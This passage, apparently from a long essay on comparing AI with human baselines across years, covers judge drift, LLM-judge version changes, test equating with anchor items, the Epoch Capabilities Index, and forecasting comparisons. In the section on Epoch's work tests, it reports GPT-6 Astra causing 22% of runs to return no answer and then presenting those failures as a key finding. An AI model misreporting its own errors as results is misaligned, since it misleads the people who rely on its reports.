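The cause is uncertain too. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so any effect of better AI must build up slowly. But the average quality of the site's models rose almost in a straight line with time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The data also end in August 2024, and standards may have kept rising with the much stronger models since then, or levelled off.

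### Using unchanged models to remove the drift

A model that stays the same can serve as a frozen reference, something that people judge again in each period to reveal drift. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated how harsh each month's voters were from pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted the result:

corrected share = observed share − month effect from other pairs

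Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of one model's comparisons in January and 25% in July. If that share also rose by 9 points in comparisons without this model over the same months, only one point of the 10-point rise is specific to this model.

Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company watching its own ratings would have concluded that its product was getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, so other models' results accounted for about 86% of the trend. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

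The correction works whether voters became pickier or prompts became harder, because either change would affect all models. Its success shows that the drift was common to the models, but it isn't further evidence that voters caused it. To hold the task fixed as well, a site could show voters the same saved prompts and answers in every period.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Arena's voters compared AI only with AI, but Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used human work as a fixed reference. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recently published paper in the participant's field. The published idea was the same both times, but nobody told the participants that an idea would be repeated.

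Between the rounds, the team used the first ratings to adjust the AI system that selected ideas, so that its choices would match the researchers' preferences. The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the unchanged human idea gained 0.44 points. Subtracting each participant's change on the human idea left a difference of −0.16 for the AI ideas, which means they showed no improvement.

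The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45. The study therefore gives no evidence that the adjustment helped, but doesn't show that the adjustment failed. The drift itself is also uncertain, because the interval for the human idea's gain runs from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were noisy, and with one repeated idea per person, a study would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.44.

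The human idea may also have been a poor guide to how people rated the AI ideas. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. When the team left these out, the uncorrected gain rose from 0.29 to 0.57, which implies that ratings of the repeated AI ideas barely changed. This inference is rough because the number of repeats varied between participants. If it is right, participants became more generous only towards the human idea, and subtracting 0.44 from the AI ideas' gain removed too much. Several frozen references, some by people and some by AI, would have made this easier to check.

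The researchers' generosity seems to have changed more than what they valued. The weight they gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not change significantly between rounds. Arena's voters also kept their ranking in 2024, but they became harsher, whereas the researchers, if anything, became more lenient. No standard yearly correction would fit both groups of judges.

### When a newer model becomes the judge

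Evaluators increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheap and fast. A model with fixed weights doesn't get tired or raise its expectations, but evaluators tend to replace it when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions from three model families score the same machine-learning research proposals, and checked how many of the top-scoring 30% changed:

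| Judge replaced | Average score | Change in the top 30% | Main problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 by 3.6 | 0.33 SD higher | 37% | The level moved | Convert the scores |
| Gemma 3 by 4 | 0.11 SD lower, possibly unchanged | 39% | The order changed | Score the old work again |
| Mistral Small 3.1 by 3.2 | 0.45 SD higher | 59% | Most scores became identical | Don't use the new judge |

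The assumption was wrong for Qwen, and the evidence for Gemma was weak. In later tests, GPT-5.5 was clearly stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model. A newer judge may therefore raise or lower scores.

A model can score the same proposal differently on a second try, so some of the turnover would have happened without a change of version. The change itself accounts for about 12 of Qwen's 37 percentage points of turnover and 14 of Mistral's 59, but 35 of Gemma's 39.

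Gemma also shows why an average can mislead. The new version was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals (0.80 SD) and more lenient on strong ones (0.43 SD). Adding or subtracting a constant can't correct for this, and no other conversion can restore the order of proposals that changed places. The new version isn't necessarily worse, since it separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the old version, which had given flawed proposals too much credit. Keeping the old version to hold the standard constant would also have kept its mistakes.

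The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone reading a few reviews might not have noticed the repeated score. On code reviews, the same version's scores did distinguish good work from bad, so a judge that works in one field may fail in another.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls on a frozen set of examples before anyone relies on a new judge. It tests first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed by more than the usual noise, and finally whether the scores have only shifted up or down overall. They chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, and two later judge replacements provide only a small test of them. The sequence still makes sense, because converting scores is pointless if the new judge gives almost everything the same score.

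### How school assessments check their markers

Large school assessments have the same problem whenever new markers score questions from an earlier year. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests pupils around the world every four years. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 2023 markers rescored answers from 2019. Markers in each country received 200 old answers per question as part of their normal work, and the organisers compared the new scores with the originals. The scoring guide for a repeated question must also stay the same.

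The main American assessment, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), also gives current markers a pool of old answers. An earlier NAEP rule, set out in NAEP's *t statistics*, used the average difference between the new and old scores:

t = mean difference / standard error of the difference

If t was below −1.5 or above 1.5, marking stopped until supervisors had dealt with the cause, usually by discussing answers with the markers or retraining them. Suppose 200 old answers score 0.05 points lower than before, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√200 ≈ 0.028, so t is about −1.8 and marking stops. With many answers, about 15% of comparisons would trigger a false alarm, but the limit was deliberately tight because a pause does much less harm than a wrong national trend.

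NAEP also checks how often old and new markers give exactly the same score. On questions with two or three score levels, this rate should be within 8% of the rate at which markers agreed with each other in the earlier year. An evaluator needs both checks, because new markers who match the old scores on 90% of answers may be making random mistakes on the other 10%, or may be scoring all of that 10% too low.

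The choice of which old answers to re-mark can itself create the appearance of drift, as Donoghue and Sgammato explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025). Suppose 80% of pupils' answers are right, and markers in both years misjudge 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If an organiser picks 100 answers that the old markers passed and 100 that they failed, the old pass rate is 50%. The new markers will pass about 61% even though they are no more lenient, because nearly a third of the failed answers were right and most of these now pass.

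Picking the old answers at random would avoid the problem in this example. Another solution is to use answers that two markers scored in the first year. The organiser takes all the answers that the first marker gave a certain score, and compares the second marker's scores with those of the new markers. If scoring has drifted too far, the organiser may have to drop the question or treat it as a different one in the second year. Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same issues arise when one automated scoring system replaces another, even if the new one is better.

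AI evaluators could borrow the method by keeping the work behind a human baseline as well as its scores. Mercor, for instance, could keep the tables its accountants produced in 2026 and mix them with a future model's, without telling the judges which is which. The judges would then apply one standard to both, and their new scores for the accountants' work would show how far that standard had moved. This is much cheaper than hiring accountants again, though it can't show how future accountants would perform. The old work also has to be hard to recognise, because judges who identify it from its format or references may treat it differently.

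### When to keep the drift

Whether to remove drift depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher measuring whether models have improved since 2023 should remove the drift, because the comparison needs a constant standard. A company measuring customer satisfaction should keep it, because a customer who expects more really is less satisfied with the same answer. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that if users' needs have risen, a current measure should reflect that. They therefore recommend reporting a fixed standard and a current one together.

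Even when judges rate people and AI at the same time, the gap in pass rates depends on where they set the bar. Suppose the quality of people's work follows a bell curve, and a model's work is half a standard deviation better on average, with the same spread. If the bar is at the human average, 50% of people's work passes and 69% of the model's, a lead of 19 percentage points. If the bar rises by two standard deviations, about 2% and 7% pass, and the lead is less than 5 points. The difference in quality hasn't changed, but a reader who saw only the pass rates might think people had nearly caught up.

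Some changes in judgment are improvements. If a judge who used to miss invented references in a chatbot's answers now spots them, adjusting the new scores to the old standard would hide real errors. Arena's votes don't show whether judges have become better at finding mistakes or have raised their standards. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to separate the two. Judges who start to reject more of the flawed answers but no more of the sound ones have probably become better at finding mistakes, while those who reject more of both have probably raised their standards.

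## How can results from different years be put on one scale?

Human baselines from different years often come from different tests, because evaluators retire tasks that have leaked or become too easy. Kolen (2025), in *Linking and Equating I*, describes a 40-item test on which the average score rises from 27 in one year to 30 in another, with a different version, or form, each time. The two averages can't show whether people improved or the new form was easier. Linking solves this by placing scores from different tests or years on one scale. It works only if the people who take the tests or some of the items stay the same.

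### When the same people take both tests

If one group takes both forms, a difference between its two averages can't come from a difference in ability. The publisher of the WAIS-5 used this design when it gave 186 people the old and new editions. With averages of Ā on form A and B̄ on form B, a score of b on form B converts to:

score on A = b − (B̄ − Ā)

This simple version assumes that scores spread equally widely on both forms. Levine (1955), in *Equating the Score Scales of Alternate Forms*, counts two forms as equated only if a single group has the same mean and the same SD on both. The formula then becomes:

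score on A = Ā + (SD of A / SD of B) × (b − B̄)

A score one standard deviation above average on form B converts to the score one standard deviation above average on form A. Another method, equipercentile equating, matches percentile ranks, so the 80th-percentile score on one form converts to the 80th-percentile score on the other.

An AI model suits this design better than people do because, if its weights don't change, it doesn't get older or remember the first test. An evaluator in 2027 who still has a form from 2024 can give the model that form, but can't give the 2027 form to people as they were in 2024.

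### When different people share some items

Test makers usually link different groups through anchor items, which are tasks kept identical across successive versions of a test. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, calls this the "nonequivalent groups with anchor test" design. In the example below, people in 2024 take form A and a new group in 2027 takes form B. Both groups also answer the anchor items, which don't count towards the score on either form.

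| | Anchor items | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2024 | 60% | 55% | not tested |
| People in 2027 | 54% | 49% (estimate) | 58% |
| AI in 2027 | not tested | 53% (estimate) | 62% |

The anchor items show how far the people have changed:

change in people = 54 − 60 = −6

If scores spread equally on the anchors and both forms, the people of 2027 would also have scored 6 points lower on form A, or 49%. They scored 58% on form B, so form B is 9 points easier:

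difference in difficulty = (58 − 55) − (−6) = 9

An AI that scores 62% on form B would therefore score about 53% on form A. It is 4 points ahead of the 2027 group and 2 points behind the 2024 group. Without the anchors, someone who compared 62% with the old baseline of 55% would have put the AI 7 points ahead of the 2024 group.

The calculation also simplifies to:

lead over people of 2024 = lead over people of 2027 + change in people = 4 − 6 = −2

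The score on form A no longer enters the calculation, so the result depends on the anchors. If the true fall in people's performance were less than 4 points, the AI would be ahead of both groups. A sample of 100 people in each year is too small to show whether it is. With an SD of 15 points on each part and a correlation of 0.8 between the anchors and form B, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's position relative to the people of 2024 runs from about −5.5 to 1.5. Narrowing it enough to exclude zero would take about 300 people in each year.

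Differences in spread also affect the estimate. If scores on both forms are spread 1.5 times as widely as scores on the anchors, a 6-point fall on the anchors corresponds to a 9-point fall on form A, and the AI's estimated score on form A is 50%.

*equate Package Vignette*, a guide to linking software, notes that the design assumes the anchors capture all of the difference in ability between the groups. Applying the result to an AI also assumes that form B is 9 points easier for the AI, as it is for people. If form B were only 3 points easier for the AI, because the test lacks measurement invariance between people and the AI, the AI would score 59% on form A and beat both groups. Giving the AI form A would measure its score directly, without this second assumption.

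### Linking with individual questions

Item response theory starts from the answers to individual questions. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

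*Linking and Equating II* (2025) divides the work into three steps: choosing a design, putting the estimates for the questions on a common scale, and converting the scores. The second step is necessary because the answers don't determine where zero is. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the formula predicts the same answers. If analysts set the average person's ability to zero in each year, they hide any change in the average between years, just as renorming does.

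The anchor items bring the change back into view. Suppose their average difficulty is −0.5 in the 2024 analysis and −0.1 in the 2027 analysis. The questions are identical, so they look harder only because the people of 2027 are weaker. The conversion is:

ability on 2024 scale = ability on 2027 scale + (−0.5) − (−0.1)

The average person of 2027 moves from 0 to −0.4. An AI with an ability of 0.3 on the 2027 scale moves to −0.1, which is again above the 2027 average and below the 2024 average. If the two analyses also use units of different sizes, the analyst first stretches one scale so that the anchors' difficulties have the same spread in both.

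This method needs more data, but each anchor provides its own estimate of the shift. If nine anchors look 0.4 harder and the tenth looks much easier, an average over all ten would hide the difference, but separate estimates let the analyst investigate the tenth and perhaps drop it.

*Linking and Equating II* also requires that both forms measure the same ability and that the conversion from A to B be the exact reverse of the conversion from B to A. The second condition rules out predicting one score from the other with ordinary regression, because regression pulls extreme scores towards the average in both directions.

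### The 1986 reading anomaly

Even identical questions can fail as anchors if the test around them changes. In 1986, NAEP, the main American school assessment, appeared to show a sharp fall in reading among American 9- and 17-year-olds since 1984. The fall looked like a loss of ability because the two assessments shared reading questions, but a drop that large in two years was hard to believe. The organisers had also changed the order of the shared questions, the subjects that appeared alongside them, and the timing and layout of the booklets.

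In a 1988 experiment to find the cause, NAEP gave randomly equivalent groups of pupils the shared questions in either the 1984 or the 1986 format. The format changes explained much of the apparent decline.

A similar mistake could reverse the conclusion in the worked example. If the 2027 organisers had put the anchors at the end of a longer session, and tiredness alone had lowered people's scores on them by 6 points, people's ability wouldn't have changed. Form B would then be only 3 points easier than form A, and the AI would be ahead of both groups. The remedy, as in 1988, is to give some of the new participants the old format when a format has to change.

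### The SAT's reference group from 1941

Linking can keep a scale's meaning constant for so long that the meaning stops being useful. The SAT, an American college admission test, reports each section on a scale from 200 to 800. Its makers set the average at 500 for about 10,000 students who took the test in April 1941, and linked later forms to that scale. Most of those students wanted to attend selective colleges. By 1990, more than a million students in each graduating class took the SAT, and they averaged about 424 on the verbal section and 476 in mathematics.

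The linked scores correctly showed that the average student of 1990 did worse than the average student of 1941, but they were easy to misread. Someone who scored 450 on both sections might have thought they were equally good at both, when they were above the 1990 average in verbal and below it in mathematics. In 1995 the College Board, which owns the test, "recentered" the scale so that the class of 1990 averaged about 500 on each section. This raised an average verbal score by about 76 points without any change in what students could do.

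The College Board published tables for converting old scores to new ones, so schools could still follow trends across the change. The conversion lost some information at the top, because every old verbal score from 730 to 800 became 800.

Linking and renorming therefore serve different purposes. Anchors in a test of accountants could let researchers in 2040 compare a model with the accountants of 2026, but would not show whether those accountants are still a sensible comparison group.

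### Leaked and unrepresentative anchors

Anchors are valuable because the same questions are reused, but reuse also makes them likely to leak. In the worked example, suppose a quarter of the anchors had leaked before 2027, raising people's success rate on them from 54% to 90%. People's 2027 average across all the anchors would then have been 63%. People would seem to have improved by 3 points since 2024, form B would seem no easier than form A, and the AI would seem 7 points ahead of the people of 2024. The verdict would be wrong even though neither form had leaked and the AI had never seen an anchor.

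Leaks are hard to measure, even when there is reason to suspect them. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked nine setups on a public leaderboard for AI agents for three kinds of leak: answers in a model's training data, answers an agent could look up during the test, and answers the testing software passed on. They couldn't rule out any of the three in any setup, and they confirmed leaks through the software in four.

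They then tested whether familiarity with a benchmark had helped GPT-4.1 name the file that programmers had changed to fix a software bug. The model succeeded on 71% of 100 tasks from a well-known benchmark and on 61% of 100 similar tasks from outside it. A 10-point gap would ruin a link, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3 to 23 points, so the test was inconclusive.

Even anchors that stay secret can become unrepresentative. They should cover the same mix of skills as the whole test. If the anchors in an accounting test all involved reconciling accounts by hand, and younger accountants left that work to software, scores on the anchors could fall while other skills held steady. The analyst would wrongly conclude that accountants had become less skilled overall and that the new form was easier than it really was.

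### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

AI benchmarks rarely share questions, but many models have taken more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use these models as the link. Their method, which Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers developed, is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats each benchmark like a single exam question:

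score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

For example, three benchmarks might each have a slope of 1. An old model scores 73% on the first, which puts its capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 50% on the second, so the second is one unit harder than the first. A newer model scores 88% on the second, two units above its difficulty, and 50% on the third, so the third is two units harder than the second. If the latest model takes only the third benchmark and scores 73%, it must be three units more capable than the old model, although the two never took the same test.

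In practice the method fits all the scores at once, so the link does not depend on any single model. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. A difference of 10 percentage points therefore reflects a much larger ECI gap on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI.

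As with exam questions, the zero point and the unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* explains that a model's value can shift when new results arrive, even if none of them concern that model, because the method estimates everything together. Anyone who quotes an ECI value should therefore include the date of the estimate.

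### Why this doesn't link groups of people

Model results can link two benchmarks because the same models took both, but the people in human baselines have usually taken only one. Nine people set the baseline on SimpleBench, and scientists who had PhDs or were working towards them set the one on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The index can estimate how much harder GPQA Diamond is for models, but not how the nine people would have done on it.

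General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to add people to the scale by treating each type of person as another AI model. With all the benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than experts. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense tasks that were easy for people but hard for AI, and experts on difficult science and mathematics. The method counted the common-sense tasks as hard, so average people's high scores on them produced high ability estimates.

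The lab then removed eight benchmarks, most of them common-sense or visual tests that people find easy. This put the groups in the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and domain experts at 2.54, compared with 2.81 for GPT-5. But most groups had only two to four scores, and these came from different people. The "skilled generalist", for example, combines scores from bachelor's graduates on school mathematics, one computer science PhD student on harder mathematics, and PhD-level scientists answering questions outside their fields.

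A follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaced the single scale with four skills, so that people could be better than models at abstract puzzles and worse at recalling science. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of four skills. The researchers had to add assumptions, including that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill. With these, all ten runs produced the same four skills, but the placement of the human groups still varied. The best models had probably passed average people at abstract puzzles in six runs, but not in the other four.

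Both analyses also give each human group one fixed level, whatever year its members took the tests. They can't detect whether people have changed, because no group took the same tasks in two different years.

### Forecasters and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus does test people repeatedly. In each tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots assign probabilities to the same future events. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones can't earn a bot its place. For each question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

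score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score about −22.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
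| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The first five results come from *FutureEval Spring Results* and the last from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The final interval follows from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935 and means that either team could really have been several points better in the summer. Individual professionals did better than the team result might suggest. Four of the ten beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

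Within a tournament, both teams answer the same questions, which controls for difficulty. An unpredictable election, for example, lowers both teams' scores. Between tournaments, however, the questions are new and the teams may change.

If the team of professionals was weaker in 2026, the gap would have narrowed even if the bots hadn't improved. If the professionals had started to use better AI tools, the narrowing would understate the bots' progress. Better bots probably explain most of the narrowing, given how much the underlying models improved between 2025 and 2026, but we can't tell from the scores exactly how much of it they explain.

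Questions also differ in how well they separate good forecasters from bad ones. If everyone gives nearly the same probability, their scores will be close, whoever is more skilled. The confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of the bots' score across questions was about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18 in spring 2026. The teams' forecasts had become much more alike, which could be because the bots had caught up, the new questions left less room for disagreement, or both.

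Metaculus already has a possible anchor. It runs its own bots with a prompt that has stayed broadly the same since 2024, and one based on OpenAI's o3 model competed in both 2025 and 2026. A change in the professionals' lead over that bot would suggest that the people or the questions had changed. The anchor would be imperfect, because an old model's knowledge goes out of date and the news service it searches may change.

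ForecastBench, a rival benchmark, compares new models with superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) whom it tested in 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* presents the latest comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses a "frozen human baseline" and that the statistical extrapolation needed to bridge the years becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The models and the superforecasters answered different questions in different years, so the result depends on how well ForecastBench adjusts for the questions' difficulty.

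The published index can also mislead readers. According to *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters' underlying score had not changed since July 2024, yet their index value fell by 4.7 points in four months. The value used to rescale the index had risen by 36.9%. A reader who followed only the index might have thought the superforecasters had got worse.

### Ceilings

A perfect score shows that a test was too easy, but not by how much. When Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on Mercor's simplified accounting tasks, it might have been just good enough for them or far better than they required. In the ECI formula, a score of 100% would imply infinite capability.

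Scores just below the ceiling cause nearly as much trouble. On ARC-AGI, the formula equates a rise from 50% to 60% with about 2 ECI points, but a rise from 99% to 99.9% with about 11, more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. One mislabelled answer could produce the second rise. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet.

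Ceilings also distort the simple method based on averages, because a loss of ability that lowers scores by 6 points in the middle of the scale lowers them much less near the top. In the worked example, a rough item-response calculation puts the AI at 53.1% on form A, almost the same as the 53% from the simple method. But if people had scored 95% on form A in 2024, subtracting the 6-point fall on the anchors would give 89% for the people of 2027, while the item-response calculation would give about 94%.

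### Do equal distances mean equal progress?

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis argues that this equality comes from the formula, not the data. On the formula's S-shaped curve, a rise in score from 50% to 73% counts the same as one from 73% to 88%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in the same order, but space them differently. IQ has the same weakness. Test makers fit scores to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the one from 130 to 145 by convention.

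Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve changes the broad picture much, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. The larger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rate of progress almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Many new benchmarks from that time tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that soon followed. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from a change in what the index measures. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster, but they combine older, shorter tasks with newer, longer ones, so they may share the distortion.

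This explanation fits the data but hasn't been proven. The evidence for a sudden acceleration is also weaker than it looks, because the method Ho and colleagues used falsely detected one in 38% of simulations with steady progress.

Comparisons of order hold even when a scale's units are unequal. An AI at −0.1 lies between groups at −0.4 and 0 on any scale that preserves their order, so the conclusion of the worked example stands. Claims about speed and distance depend more on equal units. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecasts that models will reach the level of top human performers around October 2027. It gets that date by extending a straight line from recent models to a human level of 4.53, which assumes that each unit represents the same amount of progress. The human level is based on two scores of 90%, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and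 the other from the top player of a geography game.

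## How should a human-level claim be anchored?

Linking can put a model and people from different years on one scale, but an evaluator still has to decide which people to compare the model with. They can choose a fixed group tested at a known date or a current group that evaluators retest. They can also use an absolute standard, which doesn't depend on how well people perform.

A fixed group is useful for showing when models reached a given level. Barton plots models by release date against the 37% that accountants averaged on Mercor's simplified tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed that score in spring 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, reached about 69%. If the accountants had averaged the 55% that the task writers expected of mid-level accountants, models would have passed them only a few months later. A current group suits an employer choosing between a model and the staff available today. An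 absolute standard suits a client who needs work of a certain quality and doesn't mind who does it.

### Bone scans and growth charts

Doctors who measure bone density use two comparison groups. A T-score compares the patient with healthy young adults, and a Z-score compares her with people of her own age and sex:

T = (patient's density − young-adult mean) / young-adult SD

Z = (patient's density − mean for her age) / SD for her age

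The usual young reference group for hip bone density is women aged 20 to 29 from an American survey of 1988 to 1994. Suppose they averaged 0.86 grams per square centimetre with an SD of 0.12. A 75-year-old with a density of 0.56 then has a T-score of −2.5, the World Health Organization's threshold for osteoporosis. If women her age average 0.64 with an SD of 0.11, her Z-score is only −0.7, so her bones are weak compared with a young woman's but fairly ordinary for her age. The T-score helps her doctor estimate her fracture risk, while a very low Z-score would suggest that something besides age was weakening her bones.

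If doctors used only Z-scores, they would miss the bone loss that comes with age, because the average 75-year-old always scores zero. Similarly, an evaluator who compares AI only with current professionals can miss a decline across the whole profession. The parallel is inexact because a Z-score adjusts for age, not calendar year, and its reference data may also be decades old.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its 2000 growth charts on national surveys from 1963 to 1994. Children had become heavier by the last survey, so the CDC left that survey's weights out of the charts for children aged six and over but kept its heights. Doctors call a child obese if their body mass index is at or above the chart's 95th percentile, a level that about 5% of the reference children reached. By 2017 to 2020, nearly 20% of American children reached it. If the CDC had reset the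 charts to current children, the figure would have returned to 5% and the statistics would no longer have shown the rise in obesity.

In 2022 the CDC used newer data to extend its growth charts upwards, because the old charts couldn't distinguish between children far above the 95th percentile. It left the lower curves unchanged. When models reach a test's ceiling, AI evaluators can similarly add harder tasks without resetting the human baseline.

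The CDC kept the old weights because heavier children are at greater risk of disease, a judgement about health rather than statistics. Evaluators similarly need to judge whether a change in human skill is a harmful loss. If doctors find fewer growths because they have come to rely on software, resetting the baseline to today's doctors would treat the loss as normal. But if accountants stop reconciling accounts by hand because they no longer need to, keeping a 2026 baseline would mean testing an obsolete skill.

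### An employer's standard

Epoch AI has used an absolute standard to test AI on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders checked the AI's output against the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

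The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. The 65% score also doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who missed that mistake could give the rest of the report high marks.

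*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in Epoch's November update met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. So even an absolute standard depends on whom the employer would otherwise hire.

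Epoch's standard can also drift. Its staff may expect more as their own tools improve, and the set of tasks has already changed. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If a model scores 100% on one of five tasks and 60% on the rest, it averages 68%. Removing the mastered task lowers the average to 60%, even though the model hasn't changed. If Epoch removes every task that models master, the average can never reach 100%. Keeping retired tasks in a separate score would solve this.

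An absolute standard doesn't show how people perform, either. Mercor's accountants met only 37% of the criteria on tasks from their own profession, and Epoch's staff might not score 100% on a first draft. To turn a result like Epoch's into a human-level claim, evaluators would have to grade employees' work the same way, without telling the graders who did it.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a lower bar in a study described by Fortune (2026). People with experience of each job scored the output of 41 models on more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks. They used a scale from 1 to 9, where a 7 meant the work was usable without edits. Whether work is usable is closer to what many managers want to know, but the meaning of a 7 depends on the judges, whose standards can change.

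The Remote Labor Index stores a piece of human work instead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, judges compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional produced for the same freelance project. The main result is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The stored work doesn't change, but readers may misjudge which score counts as human level. A second, equally skilled freelancer would match or beat the stored work only somewhat more than half the time. Human level on this index is therefore well below 100%, and the exact score can only be found by having other freelancers do some of the projects.

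### Which people do definitions of general AI name?

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2024) ranks AI systems by the share of people they outperform. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system at or above the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system at or above the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. To be ranked at a given level, a general AI system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks.

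These levels are far enough apart to withstand moderate drift. If the skilled adults became weaker by 0.4 SD, a model at their 50th percentile would rise to the 66th, and one at the 90th would rise to the 95th. Neither model's level would change. But a model at the 45th percentile would become "Competent" without improving.

A change in who has the skill could distort the rating more. Suppose the weaker half of translators stop translating because AI does their work, and eventually lose the ability. A model that outperformed 60% of the original group would outperform only 20% of those who remain. It would lose its "Competent" rating even though neither the model nor any remaining translator had changed.

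The higher levels are also hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a model outperforms 90% of a group, an evaluator needs at least 29 randomly chosen people, all of whom do worse than the model. Showing with the same confidence that it outperforms 99% of the group takes at least 299 people, and no sample can show that it outperforms everybody.

Morris and colleagues don't say what year the human comparison group should come from. They also leave open whether people may use tools, including AI, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they would prefer a comparison with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace. That makes sense for a decision about road safety, but the standard would rise with each generation of driver assistance. They also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, but nobody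 could compare its results across years unless the versions shared some items.

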